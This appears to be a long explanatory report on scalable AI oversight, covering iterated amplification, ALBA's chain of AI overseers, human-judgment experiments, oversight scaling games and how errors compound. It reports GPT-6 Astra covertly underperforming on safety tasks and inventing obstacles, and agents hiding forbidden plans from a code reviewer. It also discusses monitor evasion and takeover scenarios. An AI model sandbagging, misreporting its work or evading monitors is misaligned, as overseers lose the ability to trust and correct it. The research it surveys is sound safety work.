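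Developers had already started to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe, although Trębacz said the problem was not yet prominent. OpenAI measures the problem by tracking how often bugs get past the reviewer. Another risk is that the same model, Codex, both writes and reviews code. It could miss the same mistakes in review that it makes when writing, or learn to write faulty code that its reviews don't catch.

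The reviewer probably saves time when it points to a specific bug that a developer can confirm. If it finds nothing, the developer has no evidence to examine and may be tempted to treat the lack of findings as approval.

### Showing each judge very little

The other way to reduce the human time each judgment takes is to make the judgment smaller. The low-bandwidth overseer from the first section is an extreme case, since it sees only inputs from a finite set. According to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the input size that Christiano thought probably safe is equivalent to 10 words of ordinary English or 6 pixels of a coarse grey image, and the size he thought probably unsafe is equivalent to 38 words or 24 pixels. The overseer can pass larger items, such as a whole document, to other copies of itself without looking at them.

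The narrow view is meant to keep out messages that could corrupt an overseer. This danger grows with the size of the tree. In the six-level tree from the second section, which has 1,111,111 nodes, a one-in-a-million chance of corruption at each node would give a 67% chance that at least one node was corrupted. If corruption could spread, one corrupted node might compromise the whole tree. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, developers could try to verify in advance that none of them would corrupt an overseer.

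The drawback is that people can no longer use most of what they know. A translator who sees three words at a time can't translate a paragraph well. To classify a picture, the overseers would have to reduce "this is a cat" to claims about ears, then the angles of lines, and finally the brightness of single pixels, which is nothing like how people see. Christiano tried a version of this as a game between two debaters and thought the honest one could win quite easily.

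Someone also has to work out how to split each task safely before the system can run. Splitting "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action best serves those values?" is risky, though it looks sensible. The action is chosen to fit an approximate model of the user's values, which could be wrong. A high-bandwidth overseer could notice that the action was a bad idea, while a low-bandwidth one would see only its own small part of the task. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* concludes that the AI would then be learning from explicit rules that people had worked out rather than from the way people reason.

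High-bandwidth oversight is easier to try and may be enough for limited tasks over a limited period. It is also the easier test of the whole idea, because if people can't divide a task when they have 15 minutes and can read whatever they like, they won't be able to when they can read only ten words.

### What happened when people tried it

Ought (2020), a nonprofit research group, tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step of it. An expert read a film review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. One judge might see only a subclaim and its quotations, while another saw the main claim and had to assume the subclaims were true. At least four judges rated each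 step, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

The researchers collected 2,722 judgments and analyzed 49 arguments. These were the results at the settings they preferred:

| What the argument contained | Accuracy | Share of true claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 69% | 42% | 91% |

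Splitting the argument into subclaims helped people reject false claims. The judges accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. A judge who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

Even the 69% figure is generous, because the researchers chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the results. Other settings gave between 55% and 67%. Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, so a small change in the rule for combining them changed many verdicts. Ought also could not tell whether adding subclaims was better than using quotations alone.

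The mistakes show that judges can miss important information when they see only part of a text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression. At one setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had failed to notice that necessary evidence was missing, which is especially hard for someone who sees only what the argument includes.

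The experiment took a lot of human time. With subclaims, each argument took an average of 32 judgments, on top of the two experts' work. A reader could have settled most of these claims by reading a one-page review. Ought chose an easy task so that it could check the answers. The method would compare better with direct reading for a claim about a hundred books, but the experiment doesn't show that it works at that length.

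In an earlier experiment by the same group, in the autumn of 2018, programmers worked on problems in relay. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen the problem. The teams solved some problems but were less efficient than one person working alone. Sometimes a programmer spent the whole ten minutes reading what earlier programmers had written. Teams made the most progress when the previous programmer had left a clear task that needed no knowledge of the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

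EleutherAI, an open research group, tried using a language model in place of people to split up arithmetic problems. The model made more mistakes as the problems became more deeply nested, because the final answer depended on every step being right. Human judges who get each step right 90% of the time will likewise get four steps in a row right 66% of the time, and twenty in a row only 12% of the time.

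### What still helps as the AI produces more

Practice and majority votes each give a fixed saving in human time, which growth in AI output soon uses up. To keep up, a method has to become more useful as the AI improves.

Careful judgments have the best chance of doing so. If larger models need fewer examples to learn what people want, people can spend the same number of hours on fewer, better judgments while the AI's output grows. The evidence comes from a handful of models and from questions with known answers, so this is far from settled. Time alone also doesn't make a judgment careful, as the freelancers' 20 minutes of research showed. The extra time has to go into looking for evidence that the AI is wrong.

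As the AI improves, its assistance gets better, but the person may contribute less. Once the AI is better than the person at a task, letting the person accept or overrule its verdicts usually makes the result worse. Questions about what people want may be an exception. Jain and colleagues argue that humans are by definition the more accurate judges of human preferences. For the transit designs, an assistant could look up construction costs and delays, with quotations that H can check, and leave H to decide how much a more reliable service is worth. If the assistant instead said which design was better, it would be making the decision that the loop needs from H.

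Cutting work into small pieces is the weakest of the three ways to save human time. It made people do more work in both of Ought's experiments, and showing each person only a small part of the work is mainly a security measure. It saves time only when a model takes over most of the pieces, as in the 2018 algorithmic tasks. Small, explicit steps may well be easier for a model to learn and for a person to spot-check. But the method then depends on how well AI systems judge those steps, and a person sees very few of them.

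## Using earlier AI systems as overseers

Two years before the first amplification experiments, Christiano proposed having AI systems do nearly all of the judging. In *ALBA: An explicit proposal for aligned AI* (February 2016), a person oversees the training of one weak AI. That AI then gets much more time to think and oversees the training of a slightly stronger AI, which oversees the next one in the same way.

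### One round after another

The fast, newly trained agents are A1, A2, A3 and so on. The slow overseers are B0 (the person), B1, B2 and so on.

1. B0 judges a small share of what A1 does, and A1 learns to act as B0 would approve.
2. The developer gives A1 a long time to think about each question and an external memory for its notes. With these resources, A1 becomes the overseer B1.
3. B1 judges a small share of what A2 does. A2 is more capable than A1, but the developer keeps it less capable than B1.
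4. A2 gets the same extra time and memory, becomes B2 and trains A3.

The amplification comes from giving the agent extra time and memory. An agent that can reason reliably about only one paragraph can still judge a long plan if it reads it one paragraph at a time, writes down what it finds and then works from its notes. ALBA needs no person after the first round, unlike Cotra's version of the loop.

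The developer limits each agent's capacity, for example by training a smaller model or stopping training early. Without this limit, A2 might become smarter than B1 and win approval for things B1 misunderstood.

Christiano's argument that the chain stays safe is an induction from two informal claims, the oversight lemma and the bootstrapping lemma:

```
Oversight:      B(n−1) is aligned and more capable than A(n)  →  A(n) is aligned
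Bootstrapping:  A(n) is aligned  →  B(n) is aligned and more capable than A(n)
```

The person is more capable than the weak agent A1, so the oversight lemma implies that A1 is aligned. The bootstrapping lemma then implies that B1 is also aligned and is more capable than A1. The developer next sets the cap for A2 between the capability levels of A1 and B1, and the same argument applies to A2.

How fast capacity can grow from one agent to the next depends on how much an agent gains from extra thinking. Suppose the person has a capacity of 100 on some scale and A1 has 20. If long thinking multiplies an agent's capacity by 1.5, and the developer caps each new agent at 1.25 times the last one, B1 has 30 and A2 has 25. A9 would be the first agent to pass the person. If long thinking multiplied capacity by only 1.05, passing the person would take more than 30 rounds, because each new agent's capacity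 could exceed the last one's by at most 5%.

In a summary that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of Christiano's approach, could see no single consistent setup in which all the parts of the scheme would work at once. One of his arguments applies directly to the bootstrapping lemma. If a group of limited reasoners is far smarter than any member, the extra intelligence must come from the way they interact, and an interaction powerful enough to produce it might also produce goals that no member had. The same could be true of one agent that reasons in thousands of short steps.

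Christiano wrote the scheme out as a program, *alba*, with mocked-up AI capabilities, to make every step precise. In his notes to the program, he describes the system as theoretical and lists "deal-breaking problems".

### What is left for people to do

People only have to oversee A1. If that takes 50,000 judgments of 15 minutes each, they work 12,500 hours in total, no matter how many rounds follow.

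An AI overseer still can't judge everything the next agent does. B1 is more capable than A2 only because it thinks for a long time, which costs money. Suppose each judgment requires B1 to make 500 calls to A1 at one cent each, for a total of $5, and an episode of A2 costs two cents. A developer who spends as much on judgments as on running A2 could have B1 judge 1 episode in 250. If a person judged instead, at $20 per judgment, the rate would be 1 in 1,000. Christiano therefore expected the affordable rate to rise only from "very small" to "small", so A2 still has to learn from many unjudged episodes.

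B1's advantage over a person grows as computing gets cheaper. If all computing costs fall tenfold, B1 can still judge 1 episode in 250, because its costs fall along with A2's. The affordable rate for a person drops to 1 in 10,000.

Later overseers may also consult a person. If B1 does so in one judgment out of 100, the person sees 1 episode in 25,000 and the average cost of a judgment rises by 20 cents, or 4%. If computing costs fell tenfold, consulting a person at the same rate would add 40%. A developer under competitive pressure would then have a reason to train overseers to consult people less often.

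The AI overseer also learns when to ask a human for help, and it won't ask if it doesn't recognize that a task is beyond its ability.

### What a smarter overseer can miss

Christiano points to a weak step in the oversight lemma. A2 may notice something that B1 missed, even though B1 is more capable overall.

Suppose A2 writes reports and gets high scores for passages copied from an obscure book. B1 may be the better writer, but it will reward the copying if it doesn't recognize the source. A2 can find such a trick without being clever, because it makes hundreds of attempts for every one that B1 judges, and training strengthens whatever scores well.

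In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Nguyen (2020) explains that the overseer would need to know what the new agent is doing and why, because an agent might do something good only to gain trust. Christiano calls this informed oversight. The proposed solution is an overseer whose beliefs about any question are at least as good as those of any sufficiently simpler system, so that the agent in training can't know anything relevant that the overseer doesn't. It is unclear how much simpler the agent would have to be.

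One reason for hope is that the overseer and the agent could share some of their computation, which would let the overseer see how the agent reached its decision. But if developers protect the overseer from corrupting messages by letting each part of it see only a few words at a time, the overseer becomes less able to understand the agent.

OpenAI ran into a related failure with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account. When researchers gave the model safety and alignment tasks, it added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment.

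OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task looked like capabilities research and about 10% when it looked like safety research. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI saw no evidence of a strategy and thought the model might have treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly.

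For ALBA, the model's motive matters less than the fact that an overseer could miss the problem. People noticed it first, and a controlled comparison confirmed it. An overseer that scores one piece of work at a time has nothing to compare it with, so work at 10% looks like work on a hard task. This model would also make a poor overseer, because it did worse on tasks like judging the next agent's safety.

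### Can an agent stay "aligned" as it gets more capable?

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong thought ALBA was good in practice but had conceptual problems. He doubted that "aligned" means anything apart from how capable the agent is.

In Armstrong's example, a reward r matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones people have thought of. The person trains A1 on a reward like r, B1 trains A2 on a similar one, and at best the rewards get closer to r. Eventually some agent is powerful enough to take over, and it does so with its overseer's full agreement because both have the same objective. It then pushes the world into extraordinary circumstances, where it keeps maximizing r even though r no longer matches what people want.

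No agent in this story changes its goal. The last agent does the damage, but the flaw was already in A1's reward and, in a sense, in the person who trained A1. The flaw was harmless only while the agents were too weak to leave ordinary circumstances.

Christiano replied that "aligned" should mean trying one's best to do what people want. If people clearly see that maximizing r is against their interests, for example because they would lose meaningful control of their situation, then an agent that maximizes r isn't trying its best to do what they want. An aligned agent doesn't need a complete theory of human values. As Nguyen puts it, an AI can be fairly bad at understanding people and still know that they would not approve of being killed, lied to or ignored.

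Christiano conceded that a well-meaning agent could still fail through incompetence, or because its training carried over badly to new situations. But an AI with a perfect reward could fail in the same ways, so he treated this as a separate problem. Armstrong wasn't convinced, because ALBA looks needlessly complicated if the reward is not the problem.

Another reader thought Armstrong had misdescribed the scheme in two ways. First, B1 has more time than the person had to think through the consequences of an action, so it doesn't just pass on the person's reward, and each later overseer can consider stranger situations than the one before. Second, each agent maximizes only its next reward, not the total over time. All of its long-term planning therefore comes from the overseer's judgments, and in situations the overseer can't handle, the agent should be incompetent too. Armstrong agreed that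 this was roughly how ALBA would run in practice.

The second point is stronger, since an agent that can't plan beyond its overseer's judgment is unlikely to carry out a takeover that the overseer didn't favor, though this doesn't help if the overseer does favor a takeover. Armstrong's objection then depends on whether overseers get better at recognizing what people want as fast as they get better at everything else. Nguyen reports that Wei Dai worries they may not. Designing a more destructive weapon might be easier to split into smaller tasks than getting people to cooperate, and AI systems generally do best where data and feedback are plentiful, which they aren't in moral philosophy.

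### AI feedback in today's training

Developers already train models on the judgments of other models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers without human labels of harm. The model criticized and rewrote its own answers using a short list of principles, then trained on the revised versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices supplied the reward for further training. People wrote the principles and still judged which answers were helpful.

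Written principles save human time in a different way from ALBA. ALBA trains A1 on thousands of individual judgments, and A1 then passes on what it learned. With written principles, people put their effort into a document that any later overseer can read, so the guidance is less likely to change from one system to the next. But a few pages can't settle every case, and applying the principles depends on the model's interpretation.

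Zeeb (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, describes GPT-6 Astra as the first OpenAI release trained under the supervision of earlier OpenAI models. This supervision could range from watching for technical faults to scoring the model's answers, and only the scoring would correspond to B1's job.

Training a model on AI scores predictably risks teaching it the grader's weaknesses. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz reviews a successor from November 2026 and finds that it can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted. It seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not match the user's intent. This is one reviewer's impression and doesn't establish that AI grading caused the problem, but it is what one would expect from an A2 that had learned B1's weaknesses.

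### When the overseer is the weaker side

The oversight lemma requires an overseer that is more capable than the agent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when it is less capable. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer, the Guard, and an opponent, the Houdini:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them.
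- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge that can't see the source text picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program that still passes its tests, and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI that is trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides whether it escaped.

Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, on the Elo scale that chess players use. The overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference:

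```
P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))
```

With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. The last column of the table gives their estimate of successful oversight when the target AI is 400 points ahead in general ability:

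| Game | More capable overseers | More capable opponents | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improve quickly | Improve more slowly | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improve | Stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Barely improve | Improve quickly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improve | Stay about the same | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks at random is right half the time. The trends are more encouraging, since greater general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent in three of the four games. In Backdoor Code it helped the opponent more, which is a concern because AI systems produce so much code. But stronger models won there mainly because their backdoors worked more often, and the ones that worked were no harder to detect than working backdoors from weaker models.

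Engels and colleagues also modeled a chain like ALBA's, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step. In one of their examples, the final AI is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. The formula gives these results:

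| Steps | Overseer's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

Adding a step makes each step easier but creates another chance to fail. When the overseer has a 200-point advantage, two steps work best, and they still fail more than four times in five. With a 1,000-point advantage, one step would succeed 94.7% of the time and three steps 97.6%. In both cases, passing oversight along a chain helps only modestly, and success depends mostly on how strongly the setup favors the overseer.

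ALBA is supposed to create such an advantage by giving the overseer long thinking time and a memory, which the Guards did not have. If these added 400 points against an otherwise equal opponent, the overseer's chance would rise from 50% to 91%, but the experiments don't measure their effect. The experiments also used models from early 2025 that were prompted to play deceivers. The chain calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI monitor is open to the same attacks and errors as the agents it watches, so one flaw shared by all the models could defeat every step.

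### An AI that helps to align its successor

An experiment at Anthropic comes close to a real round of ALBA. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that make other models safer. In one test, the agent was Claude Sonnet 5 and the model in training was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on an index of general capability (158 against 156). The early version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally does.

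Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of ten kinds of bad behavior, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. For comparison, Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat.

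A slightly weaker model, with plenty of time and many attempts, got most of the way to the result of a full production process. This is good evidence that an earlier AI can do useful work on a later one, but weaker evidence for the oversight lemma. People chose the ten failures and the audit measured progress on them, so Sonnet 5 didn't have to decide what good behavior was.

The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8 to improve much smaller open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the target model for about half an hour and saw its score. The agents kept notes in a memory file and could read each other's results on a forum. They closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy with the forum, and 17.1% in a single trial without it.

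The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvements held up on a test the agents had never seen. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and did so on all seven failures for which the researchers proposed something. At about $4 an hour for each agent, that is roughly $130 of model time, plus the cost of training. A researcher working for up to eight hours at $150 an hour could cost as much as $1,200. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers got one attempt, while the agents' result is the best of about 150. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

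An overseer of this kind also has to be checked. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reviewed each method's code before training, and a second check afterwards searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only detected cheating, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

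They also name failures that this approach can't address. If nobody has thought of a problem, there is no test for the agents to improve on. Other failures may appear only after days of work, so each attempt takes far longer than half an hour. In both cases, people still have to work out what to measure, which is harder than scoring answers but takes fewer hours.

### Judging work without a test

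ALBA's overseers eventually have to judge work for which no test exists. *TASTE* measures this ability directly on AI safety proposals, where the best model reached 60% agreement, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers.

The details make the model's result look weaker but also more open to improvement. The model agreed on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%), nine more than expected from guessing, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models at general tasks, were near chance. So far, greater general ability has not brought better judgment of research, which is what we would expect if Wei Dai's worry is correct.

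The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers more often when the two proposals answered different questions (69% of 74 such pairs). When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal addressed it. This flaw might be fairly easy to train away because it is so specific.

The test also measured something closer to A than to B, because each model judged alone, while the researchers could talk over their disagreements. A fairer trial of ALBA would let several copies of a model search the literature, argue and revise their scores over many hours. A rise in agreement from 60% towards 77% would support the bootstrapping lemma for this kind of work. But if the copies all made the same mistake, more time would make them more confident without correcting it.

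AI systems also have trouble proposing research ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote from the literature up to 2025, and compared them with human papers published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. An overseer that can't judge whether an idea will work is likely to reward presentation, where the AI is already strong.

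### When people should leave the loop

Nguyen expects people to take part in amplification only until the AI has learned to break down tasks. In Nguyen's view, the AI will then either run both amplification and distillation by itself or be overtaken by competitors whose AI does. Christiano, commenting on a draft, agreed that the aim is a process that doesn't need ongoing work.

One of Nguyen's readers asked how "we" could still correct an AI if another AI was overseeing it. Another reader answered that people could still call a halt and demand a change to the algorithm, and that the AI would let them make it. On this view, people can stop judging individual cases and still keep the power to intervene. But that power is of little use if people can't tell when to intervene, and with GPT-6 Astra they found out when to do so because they were still working alongside the model.

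In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how people could know that the work is good. They can evaluate the work itself, or they can evaluate the process that produced it and trust the result. Experiments are easier to evaluate directly than conceptual arguments, so Carlsmith suggests automating experimental research first and using its findings to decide whether AI can be trusted with the rest. The ten measurable failures at Anthropic fit the first stage well, and research proposals belong to the second.

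*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) considers going further and letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and choosing a strategy. It argues that if people do this, they should hand over to AI only slightly more capable than the job requires. A less capable AI is easier to test and less able to deceive its testers. But the AI must also have good judgment in areas where nobody can check it. Models that do no better than chance on *TASTE* do not yet meet this requirement, and a model that quietly does less on safety research should not get the job, however capable it is.

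Companies may hand over control to AI sooner than this argument allows. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz opposes giving AI control of the future, but he expects very strong pressure to do so once superintelligence exists and thinks that simply ruling it out is not a plan.

Even a company that intends to follow something like ALBA may not pay for it. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* notes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic both rely on plans in which AI helps to align stronger AI, but expresses doubt that companies will devote the resources when the time comes. If a developer spends as much on overseers as on the agents they train, half of the combined budget goes to judging. The developer could cut the overseers' thinking time by 90% and see no drop in any score, because the same overseers assign the scores.

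## How errors grow when humans check rarely

In ALBA, people check only the first agent, so later agents can inherit any mistake they miss there. Christiano warned in 2016 that combining many calls to an agent makes the result less reliable than a single call. If a step makes ten calls and each goes wrong 1% of the time, the combination goes wrong almost 10% of the time. Over several rounds, a mistake that was extremely rare at first can become almost certain. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification was doomed, and he listed errors that amplification makes worse among the obstacles that might make it fail.

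If p is the chance that one answer is wrong, and a single wrong answer among k calls spoils the result, the new error rate is:

```
p' = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Suppose the first agent is wrong once in 10,000 answers, and each later agent learns to reproduce the result of ten calls to the one before:

| Agent | Error rate |
|---|---|
| First | 0.01% |
| One level up | 0.1% |
| Two levels up | 1% |
| Three levels up | 9.5% |
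| Four levels up | 63% |

The table is based on the assumptions that errors are independent, that distillation adds none of its own, and that every wrong subanswer spoils the result. The last assumption is too pessimistic. If an assistant gets the noise from a new tram line slightly wrong, the overseer may still pick the better transit design. If only three in ten wrong subanswers spoil the result, the error rate triples each round instead of growing tenfold, and reaches about 0.8% after four levels. If only one in ten does, the rate stays at 0.01%.

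With ten calls per step, the overseer has to catch or do without nine in ten wrong subanswers to keep errors from growing. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers fell far short of that rate and grew more confident in the wrong answers.

The oversight lemma treats each agent as either aligned or not, so it doesn't cover an agent that is aligned 99.99% of the time.

### Taking a vote

Engineers protect computers from faulty parts by running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three runs are wrong. If the runs fail independently, the chance of that is:

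```
3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³
```

In the example, ten calls raise the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A vote among three such results cuts it to 3 in a million, well below the starting rate. The next ten calls raise it to 30 in a million, and another vote cuts it to less than 3 in a billion, so the error rate now falls with every round.

Voting keeps errors from growing only if the first agent is reliable enough. With ten calls and three votes, the break-even error rate is about 0.35%. An agent that starts at 0.5% gets worse despite the voting, reaching 0.7% after one round and 1.3% after two.

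Voting over three runs triples the work. If a person splits the question and combines the answers, the three runs take 45 minutes of human time instead of 15. If a human predictor does this instead, the extra runs use only more computing, so a developer who is short of human time has a strong reason to use the predictor for voting.

Picking the most common answer doesn't work for open-ended questions, where three good answers may all be different. For these cases, Christiano proposes reliability amplification, which combines several agents that usually behave well into a group that does so more often. Three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

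If one of the three agents is bad, the result depends on whether the other two can recognize its proposal. Picking at random would leave the error rate unchanged, since three agents are three times as likely to include a bad one, but its proposal would win only a third of the time. If the bad proposal wins only one time in ten, the error rate falls to 30% of what it was. To offset a tenfold rise, the bad proposal could win no more than one time in 30.

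Christiano names several further difficulties:

- If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agents with good answers can't agree on which to choose, the error rate can't fall below 1%.
- A long task needs a plan. If the group follows one agent's plan and that agent later fails, the others can't take over unless they share the plan.
- A bad agent that is much smarter than the others can tilt the vote or propose something whose flaw they can't see.
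- Time spent arguing is time not spent on the task, so the group gets more reliable but less capable.

Amplification therefore has to add more capability than the loop loses by restoring reliability. Suppose amplification adds 5 points of capability and multiplies errors by 10, while each vote lowers capability by 1 point and cuts errors to 30% of their previous level. It takes about two votes to bring errors back to where they started, which leaves a gain of 3 points per round. If each vote removed 3 points, the loop would lose 1 point per round. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but by no means certain, that the gain would exceed the loss.

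Training by reward gives some protection against an overseer's errors, even without a vote. If an overseer fails at random on 1% of judgments, the average reward for a terrible action changes by only about 0.01, so the AI still learns to avoid it. An AI that learns by imitation may copy the failures.

### Why the copies fail together

Christiano's *universality and security amplification* describes a person who feels an irresistible urge to do harm on one day in a million. A large enough group of copies of that person should be able to reduce the risk to one day in a billion, because two copies are very unlikely to have the urge on the same day. But if a particular situation causes the failure, all the copies in that situation may fail at once. Majority voting also raises the error rate when each copy is usually wrong. If each copy gets a question wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three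 independent copies gets it wrong 65% of the time.

For rare errors, a vote removes nearly all the independent ones and none of the shared ones. These are the results after four rounds of ten calls and a three-way vote, starting from an error rate of 0.01%:

| Share of errors common to all three copies | Error rate after four rounds |
|---|---|
| None | Practically zero |
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 7% |
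| All | 63% |

Copies of one model share their training data and weights, so they probably belong near the bottom of the table. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models in a set of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models and harder questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

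Some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On a scale of shared error where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs among the 38 models studied averaged about 0.14. Pairs whose writing was organized most differently scored 0.09, and the most similar pairs scored 0.17. A developer might therefore reduce shared errors by choosing models that organize their writing differently, although the paper did not test whether such a group makes better decisions. A shared error affects a vote in the same way whether the two models share a flaw or choose the same tempting answer.

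Correlations are higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while errors among human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, the three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

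*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting by giving 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, which were right 75% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a majority of 15 such models would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote could not show which one.

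Voting has worked much better where a program can check each step. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* describes an experiment called MAKER, in which voting among a language model's answers produced a million steps without an error. Iterated amplification is for tasks where no program can check each step.

Showing each copy only a short message is another defense against inputs that make them all fail. A winning comment on Christiano's prize offer argues that this may protect each copy without protecting the system as a whole. Many simple steps can together carry out any computation, including a harmful one that an attacker has written into the input.

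### Tracing a failure to its source

Finding and fixing the first agent's mistakes before they spread could take a lot of human time. If it makes one mistake in 10,000 answers, people would have to check about 10,000 random answers to find one, which takes 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each. These checks could still miss mistakes, because an agent four levels up splits its work into subquestions that nobody thought to include when training the first agent, and the first agent may fail only on those.

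To find these questions, a developer has to start at the top and follow the splits down. With ten calls per level, one question at the top leads to 10,000 for the first agent, four levels down. A person who finds a wrong answer at the top can check the ten subanswers behind it, pick out a wrong one, check the ten behind that, and so on, which takes at most 40 checks over the four levels.

This turns the growth of errors into an advantage, because a mistake that is rare at the bottom is common at the top:

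| First agent's error rate | Error rate at the top | Random checks of the first agent to find one mistake | Checks when starting from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 63% | 10,000 | 42 |
| 0.001% | 9.5% | 100,000 | 51 |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 1 million | 140 |
| 0.00001% | 0.1% | 10 million | 1,040 |

In the first row, tracing takes ten and a half hours instead of 2,500. The adversary in Hubinger's proposal, which predicts which branches are most likely to be wrong, could reduce that time further.

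The saving depends on whether a person can recognize a wrong answer at the top level. For the transit designs, the evidence takes ten years to arrive. The person must also judge the answers at each level in between, and needs help to judge the higher ones. If the helpers share the mistake, the search will fail at the first step.

The developer also has to keep every earlier version of the AI, because the newest agent answers directly and its output contains no subanswers to check. Running the older versions again shows how they would have split the question. If the older versions get it right, the mistake came from distillation. Once people have corrected the first agent, the developer has to retrain every later agent, because each learned from the one before. This takes little human judgment but a lot of computing and time.

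### Answers that the predictor overrates

The errors described so far happen by chance. But an AI trained to get high scores also looks for its overseer's mistakes, even if it has no concept of cheating.

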